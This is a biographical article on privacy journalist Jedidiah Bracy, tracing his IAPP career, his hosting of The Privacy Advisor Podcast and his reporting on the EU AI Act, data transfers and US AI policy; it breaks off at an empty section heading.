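# Jedidiah Bracy: career as a privacy journalist and IAPP editorial director

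## Education and rise to editorial director: staff pages, profiles and Bracy's own recollections

Jedidiah Bracy is a journalist who covers privacy and data protection, the law and practice that govern how organisations collect, use and share personal information. Bracy is editorial director of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body for people who work in the field, and hosts its interview series, The Privacy Advisor Podcast. Over the past few years, their coverage has expanded to include the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Little public information is available about Bracy's career, and most of it comes from the IAPP or Bracy's own writing. The outside sources are a profile on a business website, a conference biography and an interview in the advertising trade press.

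### The IAPP and its publications

The IAPP began in 2000 as a not-for-profit association and is based in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. It trains, examines and certifies people who look after personal data for companies and public institutions, and runs conferences for them. It counts more than 100,000 professionals in its community and has members in 155 countries. It originally worked on privacy and now also covers cybersecurity law and AI governance, which includes the laws, standards and internal controls that direct how organisations build and use AI systems.

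The association calls itself "policy neutral". According to Grant Thornton's *IAPP (The International Association of Privacy Professionals)*, a background sheet from about 2018 on the accounting firm's Latvian website, this means that the IAPP neither lobbies nor advocates for any position on privacy issues. The association offers conference sessions and column space to people who disagree with one another. In October 2026 it still used the phrase in an editor's note above *Notes from the IAPP Canada*, a column by Klein, its country leader for Canada, and added that it publishes contributed opinion so that members can hear a range of views.

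The IAPP treats The Privacy Advisor as its flagship publication, with original reporting on legal developments and advice on running a privacy team. Privacy Perspectives carries opinion, Privacy Tracker follows legislation around the world, and Privacy Tech covers privacy-enhancing technology and the engineering side of compliance. The Daily Dashboard is a clipping service, and there are similar regional digests for Canada, Europe, Latin America, the United States and the Asia-Pacific region. The publications are intended for people who run privacy programmes. On 1 December 2026, most of the analysis articles on the IAPP's *News* page carried a "member" label.

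Unlike a reporter at an independent newspaper, Bracy covers an industry from inside it. His employer, the IAPP, sells training, exams and conference places to the people who read its articles. Its members include large companies, advertising-technology firms, government agencies and privacy regulators, which are also the subjects of its coverage. Members contribute to the content too. A volunteer board helps guide what the IAPP covers, and according to the IAPP's *Publications Advisory Board*, the association expects board members to contribute articles and to "Advocate for the IAPP". Practitioners write much of the material. The IAPP invites them to pitch, offers continuing-education credit in return, and doesn't accept promotional pieces.

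The newsroom is also closely tied to the rest of the organisation. Jennifer Bryant, an IAPP associate editor, reported Caitlin Fennessy's appointment as the IAPP's chief knowledge officer in *Caitlin Fennessy to lead as IAPP VP, chief knowledge officer*, and quoted the chief executive's praise of her. Bryant described the post as guiding research, publications, communications and conference programming together. Many newspapers try to keep their reporters separate from the staff who promote the company. The IAPP's policy neutrality does not create that separation, because it is only a commitment not to take sides on privacy policy, and the IAPP's stated mission includes promoting the privacy profession. This is a reason to read the IAPP's biographies of its staff as an employer's account, though it is not evidence against any particular article.

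### Education and the sequence of posts

The only source for Bracy's education and earliest jobs is The Org's *Jedidiah Bracy*, a profile on a website that publishes company organisation charts. It gives this sequence:

| Date | Study or post |
|---|---|
| 2000 | BA in history and English literature, University of New Hampshire |
| 2007–08 | Study of secondary education and teaching, University of Southern Maine |
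| 2010 | Marketing and communications coordinator, IAPP |
| 2011 | Staff writer, IAPP |
| August 2012 | Associate editor, IAPP |
| February 2013 | Editor, responsible for Privacy Perspectives, IAPP |
| February 2019 | Editorial director, IAPP |

The Org cites no sources for these entries, and only some have support elsewhere. The IAPP's staff page, *Jedidiah Bracy*, covers present duties and recent articles but not education or earlier posts. The Org is the only source for the two universities, the coordinator's job and the associate editorship. Bracy has written about having been a staff writer, a conference biography supports the years as an editor, and there is ample evidence for the current title.

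If The Org is right, Bracy joined the IAPP in marketing and moved to writing about a year later. In the profile, Bracy's career starts in 2010, with no job listed in the decade after the degree. In the sources consulted, Bracy's reporting begins at the IAPP.

Two of The Org's dates are hard to reconcile with the IAPP's *Privacy and our humanity* (2021), a personal essay Bracy published that September for the twentieth anniversary of the 9/11 attacks. In it, Bracy recalls being in Philadelphia with friends on the morning of the attacks, starting a two-month road trip across the United States and "freshly graduated from college". The Org dates the degree to 2000, at least eight months earlier. The essay also describes Bracy as "a fairly new IAPP staff writer" in June 2013, but by The Org's dates they became a staff writer in 2011, associate editor in August 2012 and editor in February 2013.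 The essay is a first-hand account written years later, while the profile is unsourced but sometimes precise to the month, so neither is clearly more reliable on dates.

The IAPP's bylines don't settle when Bracy became editorial director either, because the association prints his present title on old work. A post from 2013 is labelled "Editorial Director", some five years before The Org's date for the promotion. Headlines are a safer guide because they keep their original wording. The earliest headline on the staff page to use the title is that of a newsletter column, "Notes from the IAPP Editorial Director, June 5, 2020". This is consistent with a promotion in February 2019 but doesn't confirm the month.

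### 2013: the Snowden disclosures and a new blog

The year 2013 was formative for Bracy. In June, newspapers began publishing classified documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), about the scale of the agency's surveillance. Bracy's essay calls it "a hell of a time to be a privacy reporter" and recounts the first days. On 6 June, news broke of a secret court order that let the NSA collect the telephone records of millions of Verizon customers. Reports followed on 7 June about PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from large US technology companies, and on 8 June about Boundless Informant, an NSA tool for tallying what the agency had collected.

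Bracy wrote this recollection eight years later, and it is more about what they watched happen than what they published. They mention no article from those weeks in the essay, and the contributions on the staff page go back only to 2020. Their account is good evidence that they were reporting on privacy for the IAPP during the disclosures, but it is not known which stories they wrote.

In the essay, Bracy writes that after 2001 US agencies looked for terrorists by gathering data on everybody, and that the 2013 leaks exposed the practice. The leaks later led to a compliance problem for the IAPP's readers. Europe's highest court struck down Safe Harbor, an arrangement under which companies sent Europeans' personal data to the United States, because the US government had access to that data. It later struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, in the ruling known as "Schrems II". By then Bracy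 was covering the subject as editorial director, and the staff page includes their 2020 news report on the second ruling.

The same essay shows that policy neutrality does not restrict an editor very much. In it, Bracy described the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq as having "arguably disastrous results" and called for strong data protection and ethical frameworks. He took no position on a pending bill, and the essay ran in Privacy Perspectives, the opinion blog.

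That blog went live on 21 February 2013 and was publicly unveiled at the IAPP's Privacy Summit in March, according to Bracy (2013), in *The Top Privacy Perspectives Posts of 2013*. The launch post, which has no byline, introduced the IAPP's "first-ever blog" as a forum where experts from industry, advocacy groups and government could have "difficult but necessary discussions" about privacy. The Org lists Bracy as taking charge of Privacy Perspectives that same month, and Bracy's year-end message, which thanks the contributors and calls the blog "new territory for us", reads like an editor's. Bracy therefore probably edited the blog from the start. There is no record of who first proposed it.

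The eleven popular posts on the year-end list give some idea of what Bracy was editing, and they covered more than surveillance. An experiment with social media came first, followed by a piece on the internet of things and a rebuttal of Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, on whether privacy is an anomaly. Others dealt with consent for cookies and with the rules that multinational companies adopt for moving data between their own offices. "The Impact of PRISM on International Data Flows" came eleventh.

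At some point the job grew to include Privacy Tech. RSA Conference, a large information-security event, published an undated speaker's biography, *Jedidiah Bracy*, which describes Bracy as editing both blogs and writing features for The Privacy Advisor and Privacy Tracker. It gives Bracy's title as "Publications Editor", which The Org does not list. Speakers or their employers usually supply such biographies, so this one may not be independent of the IAPP. It is still the clearest description of Bracy's work before the promotion, and it shows that Bracy commissioned other people's opinion pieces while continuing to report.

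### Editorial director

As editorial director, Bracy oversees The Privacy Advisor, Privacy Tracker, Privacy Perspectives, the Daily Dashboard and the regional digests, as well as a team that produces white papers, surveys, guidance and books other than those for certification preparation. An undated IAPP list of publications staff has thirteen people besides Bracy, including a managing editor, a news editor, two staff writers, two copy editors and two layout designers. Bracy appears among the directors, a tier below the vice presidents, on the IAPP's *Staff* list, which covers senior management.

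Bracy's listed duties largely overlap with those of Sam Pfeifle, a former content director. According to the IAPP's *Sam Pfeifle*, he too oversaw the Daily Dashboard, The Privacy Advisor, the blogs and the books, but his job extended to training and to content for KnowledgeNet, the association's network of local chapters. Bracy's listed duties include neither. Their titles differ, and the IAPP does not describe either role as the successor to the other. Pfeifle also came to the association by a different route, having started at an alternative weekly, The Portland Phoenix, and then run several trade publications.

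Bracy has held at least two IAPP credentials. The publications staff list includes Bracy's CIPP/E and CIPP/US, the European and US versions of the Certified Information Privacy Professional qualification. In September 2021, an editor's note in the short IAPP news item *Op-ed* (2021) listed just CIPP. The senior staff list shows no credentials for Bracy, although it does for several colleagues, so it is unclear whether the certifications are current.

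The director's job includes discussing the association's research with the press. In May 2021, the week the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) reached three years in force, Bracy spoke to AdExchanger, a digital advertising trade publication, about the IAPP's annual survey of companies that sell privacy software. The interview appeared in *The Privacy Tech Vendor Landscape Exploded In 2021* (2021). The IAPP found 44 vendors when it began counting in 2016 and more than 350 by 2021.

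Bracy traced the growth to companies' preparations for the GDPR in the two years between its adoption and 2018, when it took effect. Early products helped companies find out what data they held and where it went. Consumer-facing tools for consent, deletion and moving data elsewhere followed in 2018 and 2019. Bracy expected the next wave to deal with cross-border transfers because of "Schrems II".

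Bracy also said in the interview that readers had complained the IAPP's vendor report was now so long it was hard to use, a particular burden for privacy staff, who tend to have smaller budgets than security staff. Bracy warned buyers against any vendor that promised full GDPR compliance, because lawyers and academics doubted that full compliance was possible, and added that software would not remove the need for human work. Asked how much of the boom was opportunism and how much was real demand, Bracy replied, "I honestly can't say."

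The count barely moved after that. The sixth edition, from IAPP (2022), listed 364 vendors, and the association has since stopped updating the report.

Bracy appears still to be editorial director in late 2026, though the most recent evidence is weak. On 22 November, the Apple Podcasts listing for Bracy's *The Privacy Advisor Podcast* named them as editorial director and host. But the newest episode shown was from 10 April, and the description seemed not to have been revised for some time, since it gave the IAPP 70,000 members in 100 countries, well below the figures the association now uses. Better evidence comes from the start of the year, when the IAPP's introduction to Bracy's *A look ahead at digital policy in 2026 with Omer Tene* called Bracy editorial director in the body of the text. A 2026 version of the IAPP's *Publications Advisory Board* page also lists Bracy as editorial director.

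## Hosting The Privacy Advisor Podcast: the episode archive

The Privacy Advisor Podcast had been running for more than four years when Bracy became its host. Angelique Carson, then editor of The Privacy Advisor, started it in 2016 because her boss, Sam Pfeifle, told her to. According to the IAPP's *Top 10 podcasts privacy pros downloaded this year*, she was "slightly annoyed" because she knew nothing about podcasts and didn't listen to any.

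Her first guest was Omer Tene, then the association's vice president of research and education. The IAPP's launch notice, *Omer Tene geeks out on privacy*, promised interviews with privacy professionals about "news, the profession and, well, anything else that comes up". The show's archive, The Privacy Advisor Podcast (2016), dates the interview to 22 March 2016. It also lists an item on Privacy Shield four days earlier, but the IAPP called the Tene interview the first release.

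Careers were a large part of the early episodes. The second, the IAPP's *Hilary Wandall* (2016), was an 18-minute conversation with the chief privacy officer of the drug company Merck about what makes a good privacy officer and what it is like to be a woman in the industry. In the IAPP's *K Royal* (2016), Carson talked to a privacy officer who had been a nurse and a lawyer. Episodes soon became more frequent, with one released every Friday from December 2 to 23, 2016. In the IAPP's *100th episode special edition*, released about three years after the launch, the plaintiffs' lawyer Jay Edelson interviewed Carson.

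### Bracy's early appearances

Bracy was on the show within months of its launch. In the IAPP's *What went down at P.S.R. 2016; a recap*, released on 23 September 2016, Bracy joined Carson and Pfeifle to discuss the association's Privacy. Security. Risk. (P.S.R.) conference. They talked about driverless cars, the technology industry's support for privacy staff, and what had and hadn't worked at the event. Bracy also took part in that December's review of the year. According to the IAPP's *Miss some of our podcasts?*, it covered the dispute between Apple and the FBI, Privacy Shield and Pokémon Go.

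Bracy appeared as the reporter rather than as one of a panel in the 17 February episode, the IAPP's *What went down at RSA?* (2017), and described a week at the RSA Conference in San Francisco. Bracy mainly observed that more companies were selling tools to help others protect personal data, and that privacy and security work were becoming harder to separate. The IAPP had just released a report on those vendors, so the episode also promoted in-house research. Four years later, Bracy discussed the same market with AdExchanger.

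Two more group episodes followed that year. In an April episode of The Privacy Advisor Podcast (2017), "Editor Jed Bracy" and three colleagues previewed the IAPP's Global Privacy Summit. In October, Bracy, Carson, Pfeifle and Emily Leach recorded another P.S.R. recap, in which they were introduced as "slightly sleep deprived and delusional".

### October 2020: a new host

Carson's last known episode as host, *Julia Angwin and Surya Mattu on how to know who's tracking you*, came out on 9 October 2020. Her guests were two journalists from The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, who had built a tool for finding trackers on websites. The IAPP named her as host in its introduction, as it had two weeks earlier for *Reflecting on the US Senate privacy law hearing and SAFE DATA Act*.

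The next episode in the archive of The Privacy Advisor Podcast (2020), dated 27 October, was Bracy's interview with the Californian privacy campaigner Alastair Mactaggart. In *Notes from the IAPP Editorial Director, Oct. 30, 2020*, Bracy (2020) called it "my first episode" and said the conversation had taken place "last Friday", 23 October. Bracy therefore took over as host between 9 and 23 October.

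The IAPP seems to have given the change of host little publicity. An IAPP (2020) newsletter column of 16 October was mostly about Californians' right to stop companies selling their data. *Notes from the IAPP, Oct. 23, 2020* (Duball, 2020) covered the online version of P.S.R. and a new book on California privacy law. Neither column mentioned a new host, and Bracy's column of 30 October did not mention Carson. An announcement may have gone out on air or on social media.

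The reason Carson stopped hosting is unknown. Silicon Flatirons' undated biography, *Angelique Carson*, lists her later job as director of content at Osano, a privacy-software company. The IAPP now shows a job title from another company, TerraTrue, beside her October 2020 episode, but it updates old bylines, so the title doesn't show when she left the association.

By December the IAPP was calling Bracy "host" in *Carissa Véliz on privacy, AI ethics and democracy*, an interview with an Oxford philosopher about her book. The show's standing description also changed. The old one, still attached to a Winamp listing of the podcast, had Carson asking privacy professionals about "their job struggles and triumphs". The current one has Bracy interviewing "privacy pros and thought leaders" and doesn't mention job struggles.

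### Format and frequency

Bracy usually talks to one guest. Most episodes last between 36 and 47 minutes, according to the Play Podcasts directory, though that figure also covers some of Carson's episodes. As with Carson's episodes, members can count listening towards the continuing education they need to keep their IAPP certification.

Much of the format was in place before Bracy took over. Carson recorded interviews in front of conference audiences, including one at P.S.R. in 2017 about the data breach at the credit bureau Equifax. Bracy has also interviewed guests on conference trips, including Anu Talus in Brussels. The annual review also began under Carson, who closed 2019 with a group of that year's popular guests in the IAPP's *2019 was brutal so to 2020* (2019).

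Bracy's first annual review was the IAPP's *Privacy in 2020* (2020), released on 18 December. The guests were Tene, by then the association's chief knowledge officer, and Caitlin Fennessy, then its research director. They discussed the pandemic, the "Schrems II" ruling, California's Proposition 24 and new or proposed laws in Brazil, Canada, China and India. Tene, by then a partner at the law firm Goodwin, returned in January 2026 to discuss the year ahead. According to the IAPP's description, the 42-minute conversation covered geopolitics, state laws, children's safety and the EU's plans to revise its digital rules.

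Episodes came out less often at first under Bracy. His first two were more than five weeks apart, compared with two weeks for Carson's last two. Play Podcasts describes the show as monthly, but from late 2025 it came out about every two weeks. The dates below come mainly from the archive of The Privacy Advisor Podcast (2025) and the show's 2026 front page.

| Date | Guest or subject |
|---|---|
| 7 November 2025 | Guest episode with Alex LaCasse |
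| 20 November 2025 | Anu Talus, European Data Protection Board |
| 12 December 2025 | Lorrie Cranor, Carnegie Mellon University |
| 17 December 2025 | Laura Caroli, former EU AI Act negotiator |
| 9 January 2026 | Omer Tene on the year ahead |
| 6 February 2026 | Tom Kemp, California Privacy Protection Agency |
| 27 February 2026 | Data protection laws in the Asia-Pacific region |
| 10 March 2026 | Large language models and data protection principles |
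| 27 March 2026 | Transatlantic data |
| 10 April 2026 | Alyson Stoner on children, social media and AI |

LaCasse, who writes for the IAPP, is the first known guest host since Bracy took over. This appears to have been a one-off, because Bracy was back for the next episode.

The Stoner interview is the latest known episode. Castfox, a podcast directory, lists it at just under 26 minutes, well short of the usual range. Directories can lag behind a show's own feed, so there may be later episodes.

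Castfox also estimates that a new episode gets between 1,001 and 10,000 listeners in its first month or so. The eighth episode on the IAPP's *Top ten podcasts of 2017* had 1,841 listens. That falls within Castfox's range, which is too wide to show whether the audience has grown since Carson's time.

### Alastair Mactaggart on Proposition 24

Politicians, regulators, academics and lawyers have been on the show. In 2021, Ohio's lieutenant governor, Jon Husted, talked to Bracy about his state's privacy bill. The IAPP's pages for the Mactaggart, Talus and Kemp interviews have a short introduction and no transcript. They give the subjects of each conversation but not Bracy's exact questions or how hard he pressed.

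The first episode, *Alastair Mactaggart on California's Prop 24*, featured the property developer behind the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Mactaggart was now asking voters to strengthen the law through Proposition 24, on the ballot on 3 November 2020. In the introduction, listeners heard that the measure would give residents more protection and businesses new rules to follow. Bracy wrote in his column that week that he and Mactaggart had discussed what a yes vote could mean for a federal privacy law and for data transfers with the EU.

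Bracy also warned listeners that the measure did not split consumer groups and industry in the usual way. The Markup reported that the American Civil Liberties Union and a coalition of advertisers both opposed it, while Consumer Watchdog and Common Sense Media supported it. Two prominent privacy groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, took no position.

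Because opinion was so divided, the choice of guest is open to criticism. Bracy gave the measure's main backer an episode a week before the vote, and the show released nothing else until December, so no opponent got the same chance. That is awkward for an association that calls itself policy neutral. But in the column, Bracy mentioned the opposition from industry and some privacy advocates, and urged readers to vote without telling them which way.

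The measure passed. Most of its changes were to take effect on 1 January 2023, according to *Demystifying the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA)* (2020), a podcast by the law firm Kelley Drye. The measure also created a new regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, whose director was later one of Bracy's guests.

### Anu Talus on European enforcement

Talus has chaired the European Data Protection Board since May 2023. The board brings together the EU's national privacy regulators and tries to ensure they apply the GDPR consistently. It also issues guidance and advises the European Commission. An interview with its chair is useful to IAPP members because the board's guidance affects their work.

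Bracy met Talus in Brussels, where the IAPP held its Europe Data Protection Congress on 19 and 20 November (IAPP, 2025). On the 19th, the Commission published its Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. In its introduction to Bracy's *EU enforcement and guidance*, the IAPP said the conversation took place on the eve of that release and covered the board's priorities and current work.

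The episode came out on 20 November, a day after the package, but Talus had recorded the interview before the Commission released the text. It therefore covers the board's plans just before its main law came up for revision, and doesn't include the board's reaction to the published text. In December, Bracy interviewed Caroli about the package's proposed changes to the EU AI Act.

### Tom Kemp on enforcement in California

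In his interview with Kemp, released on 6 February 2026, Bracy continued a story he had begun with Mactaggart. Kemp had become executive director of the California Privacy Protection Agency (now CalPrivacy) in April 2025. The Privacy Advisor Podcast (2026) introduced the agency as the first dedicated privacy regulator in the United States.

Much of the 45-minute conversation was about the Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP), which opened to Californians on 1 January and lets them send deletion requests to data brokers. In *California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP)*, Kemp (2026) used the state's legal definition of a broker as a business that knowingly collects and sells personal information about consumers with whom it has no direct relationship. People often don't know which brokers hold their data, so a central platform saves them from finding each one.

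More than 215,000 residents had signed up in about five weeks, and the system covered more than 500 registered brokers, according to the introduction to Bracy's *California privacy enforcement in 2026* (2026). Those figures show demand for the service, but not how much data the brokers had deleted. Bracy and Kemp also discussed the agency's priorities for the year and its appointment of Sabrina Boyson Ross as its first chief auditor. The agency's new rules on automated decision-making, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, which The Privacy Advisor Podcast listed among the work under way, were probably more pressing for companies.

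### How many episodes?

Podcast directories give different totals for the archive. Play Podcasts lists 101 episodes of Bracy's show and Podstatus lists 100. These two figures are consistent, because Podstatus made its count after the episode of 27 March 2026 but before the Stoner interview in April. Podm8 lists 158 episodes for what it calls a podcast by Bracy.

None of these counts is limited to Bracy's own episodes. Play Podcasts lists the show as starting in 2019, three years late, and Podm8's list includes interviews from early 2020, when Carson was still host. Even the full run is probably longer than 158 episodes, since Carson reached her hundredth in about 2019 and Play Podcasts lists another hundred or so from that year on. Bracy hosted fewer episodes than the Play Podcasts total, which includes Carson's from 2019 and most of 2020. He hosted only the last three episodes of 2020, the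 show's busiest year.

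## From data protection to AI governance: the record of articles and interviews

Bracy's byline record starts in mid-2020, when the biggest story was the movement of personal data between Europe and the United States. The oldest articles on Bracy's IAPP staff page include the "Schrems II" report and one on talks about an "enhanced" Privacy Shield. Brexit soon raised a similar issue for data moving from the EU to Britain. Data can move freely from the EU to another country if the European Commission finds that country's law "adequate", or roughly as protective as the EU's own. The following winter, Bracy reported on a stopgap agreement with Britain and on the Commission's draft decisions finding British law adequate.

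Bracy discussed similar subjects on the podcast. In March 2021 he released an interview with Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who wanted democracies to settle the data transfer problem with a treaty. Later that month he interviewed Finn Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council, whose complaint had led Norway's regulator to propose a $12 million fine against the dating app Grindr. Virginia's governor signed a state privacy law on 2 March, and three days later a lawyer explained on the show how it overlapped with California's laws and the GDPR.

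AI became a subject of the show gradually. The title of the December 2020 interview with Carissa Véliz includes AI, but her book, *Privacy Is Power*, is mostly about data collection and its effects on democracy. The first episode mainly about an AI technology came out on 14 May 2021. Its guest, Ben Bland, chaired a group at the engineering body IEEE that was writing an ethical standard for "empathic technology", which includes software that tries to detect people's emotions. Bracy probably hosted the episode, since they were the show's regular host by then, but its introduction doesn't name a host and the staff page doesn't list it.

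That July, Bracy talked to Joseph Turow about his book on companies that analyse customers' voices for marketing. In the autumn, he and the director Shalini Kantayya took part in a conference screening of *Coded Bias*, her documentary about discrimination by facial recognition and other algorithms.

### The AI Act, 2021–24

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The law bans a few uses of AI and puts its heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. It first appeared in one of Bracy's headlines eight months later, on 16 December, when he released an interview with Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist covering EU technology policy. They discussed it alongside four other proposed laws, which covered data sharing, competition and online platforms.

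Bracy's coverage became much more detailed in November 2022. On a trip to Brussels for the IAPP's congress, Bracy visited the office of Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, to interview him. Tudorache was one of the EU AI Act's two co-rapporteurs, the members who lead Parliament's work on a bill. The Privacy Advisor Podcast released the 54-minute conversation on 1 December. According to the IAPP's *The EU AI Act*, the conversation covered the law's risk categories, its overlap with the GDPR and what it would mean for privacy professionals.

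Bracy also wrote a long article based on the trip, *A look at European Parliament's AI Act negotiations*. He reported Tudorache's estimate that 80 to 90 per cent of AI activity would fall outside the law, then described the disputes over the rest, including one about the definition of AI. Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German member Axel Voss, wanted a narrow definition so that the Act wouldn't duplicate existing rules. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now, a digital rights group, thought a narrow definition would leave out harmful systems.

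Zenner also questioned whether human oversight always makes a system safer. The Act would require it for high-risk AI, including a system that guides advanced eye surgery. Zenner argued that if the system is more precise than any surgeon, a doctor who steps in could injure the patient. Alberto Di Felice of DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, complained that companies would get two years to comply and that the technical standards they needed didn't exist yet.

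Bracy took no side in these disputes. The closest thing to an opinion in the article is a remark that a delayed AI Act could share the "purgatorial fate" of the ePrivacy Regulation, a proposal on electronic communications that had been stuck for years.

Zenner expected Parliament to vote by the end of March 2023, but it voted in June, by 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions. In the IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*, Bracy described the bans Parliament wanted, including one on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Parliament also wanted companies to assess the risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, before releasing them in the EU.

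Bracy quoted Parliament's president and both co-rapporteurs. The only critic in the article was Access Now, which welcomed much of the text but also wanted bans on AI used in migration. Nobody from industry appeared, so readers got less of the case against the law than they had in 2022.

Bracy's staff page lists eleven items from that winter, running from a report on an IAPP conference in Boston in early November to the member states' vote on 2 February 2024. Eight are about the AI Act. By November the Act was in trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, the Commission and the Council (which represents national governments) settle a final text.

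On 10 November France and Germany led a push to drop the planned rules on foundation models, arguing that they would hurt European start-ups such as Mistral, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of the meeting. Bracy was at the IAPP's Brussels congress the following week and interviewed Tudorache and Zenner separately. In the IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Zenner recalled leaving the meeting thinking the chance of a deal was at most 10 per cent, but he now put it at 50 per cent. Tudorache was more hopeful. He said the negotiators had to settle three connected disputes at once: foundation models, police use of biometric identification, and the division of enforcement between the EU and its member states.

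Those interviews were Bracy's own reporting, but the EU AI Act negotiations were harder to cover first-hand. For the IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023), an account of a 22-hour session in December, Bracy relied on Reuters for the provisional terms on foundation models and on Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, for the dispute over policing. The article also quotes Daniel Leufer of Access Now, who was outside the talks and called the proposed compromise on banned uses "an absolute disgrace".

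On 8 December, negotiators reached a deal on the EU AI Act. Three days later Bracy released a second interview with Bertuzzi, who was by then covering the talks for Euractiv. The IAPP's *Luca Bertuzzi on the EU AI Act's political deal and what's next* praised his reporting for giving insight into a closed process. In January 2024 Bertuzzi posted an 892-page working version of the text, and Laura Caroli, a parliamentary adviser, shared a 258-page one. Bracy relied heavily on Bertuzzi, and for the IAPP's *EU AI Act* he combined Bertuzzi's reporting with analysis by IAPP colleagues.

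One of those colleagues, Joe Jones, said the duties on high-risk systems would not apply for 36 months. In the final law, that period covers only AI built into regulated products. Other high-risk uses got 24 months, which set the August 2026 deadline that Bracy later reported on.

The member states approved the text unanimously on 2 February. In the IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*, Bracy reported that Germany's digital minister had dropped his opposition days earlier and that France still had reservations. The article quotes a commissioner, a Spanish diplomat and Cornelia Kutterer, an academic who called the vote "a relief". She and Zenner had spoken on an IAPP panel about the Act that week. The staff page lists the story under Bracy's name, but the IAPP's *EU AI Act clears major hurdle* credits the coverage jointly to Bracy and Caitlin Andrews, a staff writer, so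 some other work on the page may also be shared.

### Laura Caroli and the changes to the Act

Caroli had been the lead technical negotiator for Brando Benifei, the other co-rapporteur. Bracy interviewed her for 50 minutes in an episode released on 1 May 2024. They discussed how the Act differs from the GDPR, the rights it gives individuals, and how to write a law for technology that changes quickly. She returned on 17 December 2025 to discuss the Digital Omnibus, which included a delay to the high-risk rules.

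Caroli has inside knowledge of the law but also a stake in it. She was the only guest on each episode, and the descriptions don't show how far Bracy challenged her. The following April, Bracy reported in the news article *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that 12 hours of talks had failed over AI in products that other laws already regulate, such as toys and medical devices. The article quoted Caroli alongside people who disagreed with her. She saw nothing good in the delay, while DIGITALEUROPE's director general welcomed it as another chance to spare companies up to €31 billion in compliance costs.

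The talks succeeded a week later. Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* describes a deal that moved the deadline for uses such as hiring, education and policing to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into products to 2 August 2028. The deal also took machinery largely out of the Act and banned "nudifier" apps. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, said the changes rolled back protections, while the Computer & Communications Industry Association thought they simplified too little. Zenner liked the changes but wanted a larger overhaul. Bracy again added no personal view. The most sceptical comment from within the IAPP came from Isabelle Roccia, its managing director for Europe, who wondered whether legislators should have taken more time over the original law.

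Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed the AI Act changes on 7 May 2026 and intended to adopt them before 2 August. But an IAPP headline of 19 November, "One year on, Digital Omnibus may face delays", suggests some of the wider package was still unfinished.

### AI policy in the United States

The United States had no equivalent law, so Bracy's American coverage focused more on voluntary guidance, hearings and state bills. In February 2023 he interviewed Reva Schwartz of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about its new AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. He later spoke to Suresh Venkatasubramanian, co-author of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Schwartz returned for an August 2024 episode to describe a NIST programme that tests how AI systems behave in real-world settings.

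In May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a New York University professor. The three agreed only that there should be some rules, and the IAPP's *US Senate hearing showcases consensus for AI guardrails*, which the staff page lists among Bracy's contributions, described a different proposal from each. Altman suggested licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses, stricter where the risk was higher. Marcus thought the country probably needed a cabinet-level body.

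The article gives Montgomery a lot of space and ends with her doubt that pausing AI development would be practical. She was also on the advisory board of the IAPP's new AI Governance Center. The article discloses this, which is good practice, but the association was still clearly reporting on one of its own advisers.

By January 2025, Bracy expected little from Congress and turned to the states. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator who had helped write his state's privacy law, was working on an AI bill. He also belonged to a group of more than 200 state lawmakers and other officials who exchanged ideas on AI policy. Bracy asked him about that work and the bill's prospects.

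Data protection and AI governance overlap closely in the interview of 10 March 2026 with Jevan Hutson, who teaches law at the University of Washington. Hutson had co-written an article on machine unlearning, a set of methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained AI model. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased. A company can delete a record from an ordinary database, but if a model has been trained on that record, deleting it does not undo the changes that training made to the model's internal numbers. Retraining the model from scratch without the record would solve the problem, but it is very expensive. Unlearning methods are meant to approximate the same result at lower cost, and Hutson presented them as tools for both companies and regulators.

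### How much of the podcast is about AI?

The table sorts every episode from 2021 and 2025 by the main subject of its title and published description. An episode counts under AI only if its main subject is AI systems or robots, or how to regulate or manage them.

| Main subject | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and robotics | 1 | 5 |
| US privacy legislation | 4 | 0 |
| Consent, product design and consumer tracking | 4 | 0 |
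| Data transfers and government surveillance | 2 | 0 |
| EU data protection, competition and digital law | 2 | 2 |
| Cybersecurity law | 1 | 0 |
| General books on privacy | 1 | 1 |
| Children and online safety | 0 | 2 |
| Privacy careers and the profession | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **15** | **13** |

The 2021 episode covers emotion detection. Bracy hosted four of the five episodes from 2025, interviewing Maroney, Caroli, Casovan and the Google engineer Erin Relford, who discussed robots and privacy. Alex LaCasse guest-hosted the other, on AI governance.

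A looser rule would shrink the difference. Turow's voice analysis and Bertuzzi's first interview could count as AI, bringing the AI total to three of 15 in 2021. Relford's episode could count as privacy, leaving four of 13 for AI in 2025. AI's share would still rise, from a fifth to just under a third.

By the same strict rule, AI was the main subject of one of seven episodes in 2022, four of 11 in 2023 and four of nine in 2024. The share jumped in 2023 and has changed little since. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and the AI Act was entering its final negotiations, so there was plenty of AI news to cover. With so few episodes a year, a single episode changes the share noticeably.

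### The IAPP's expansion

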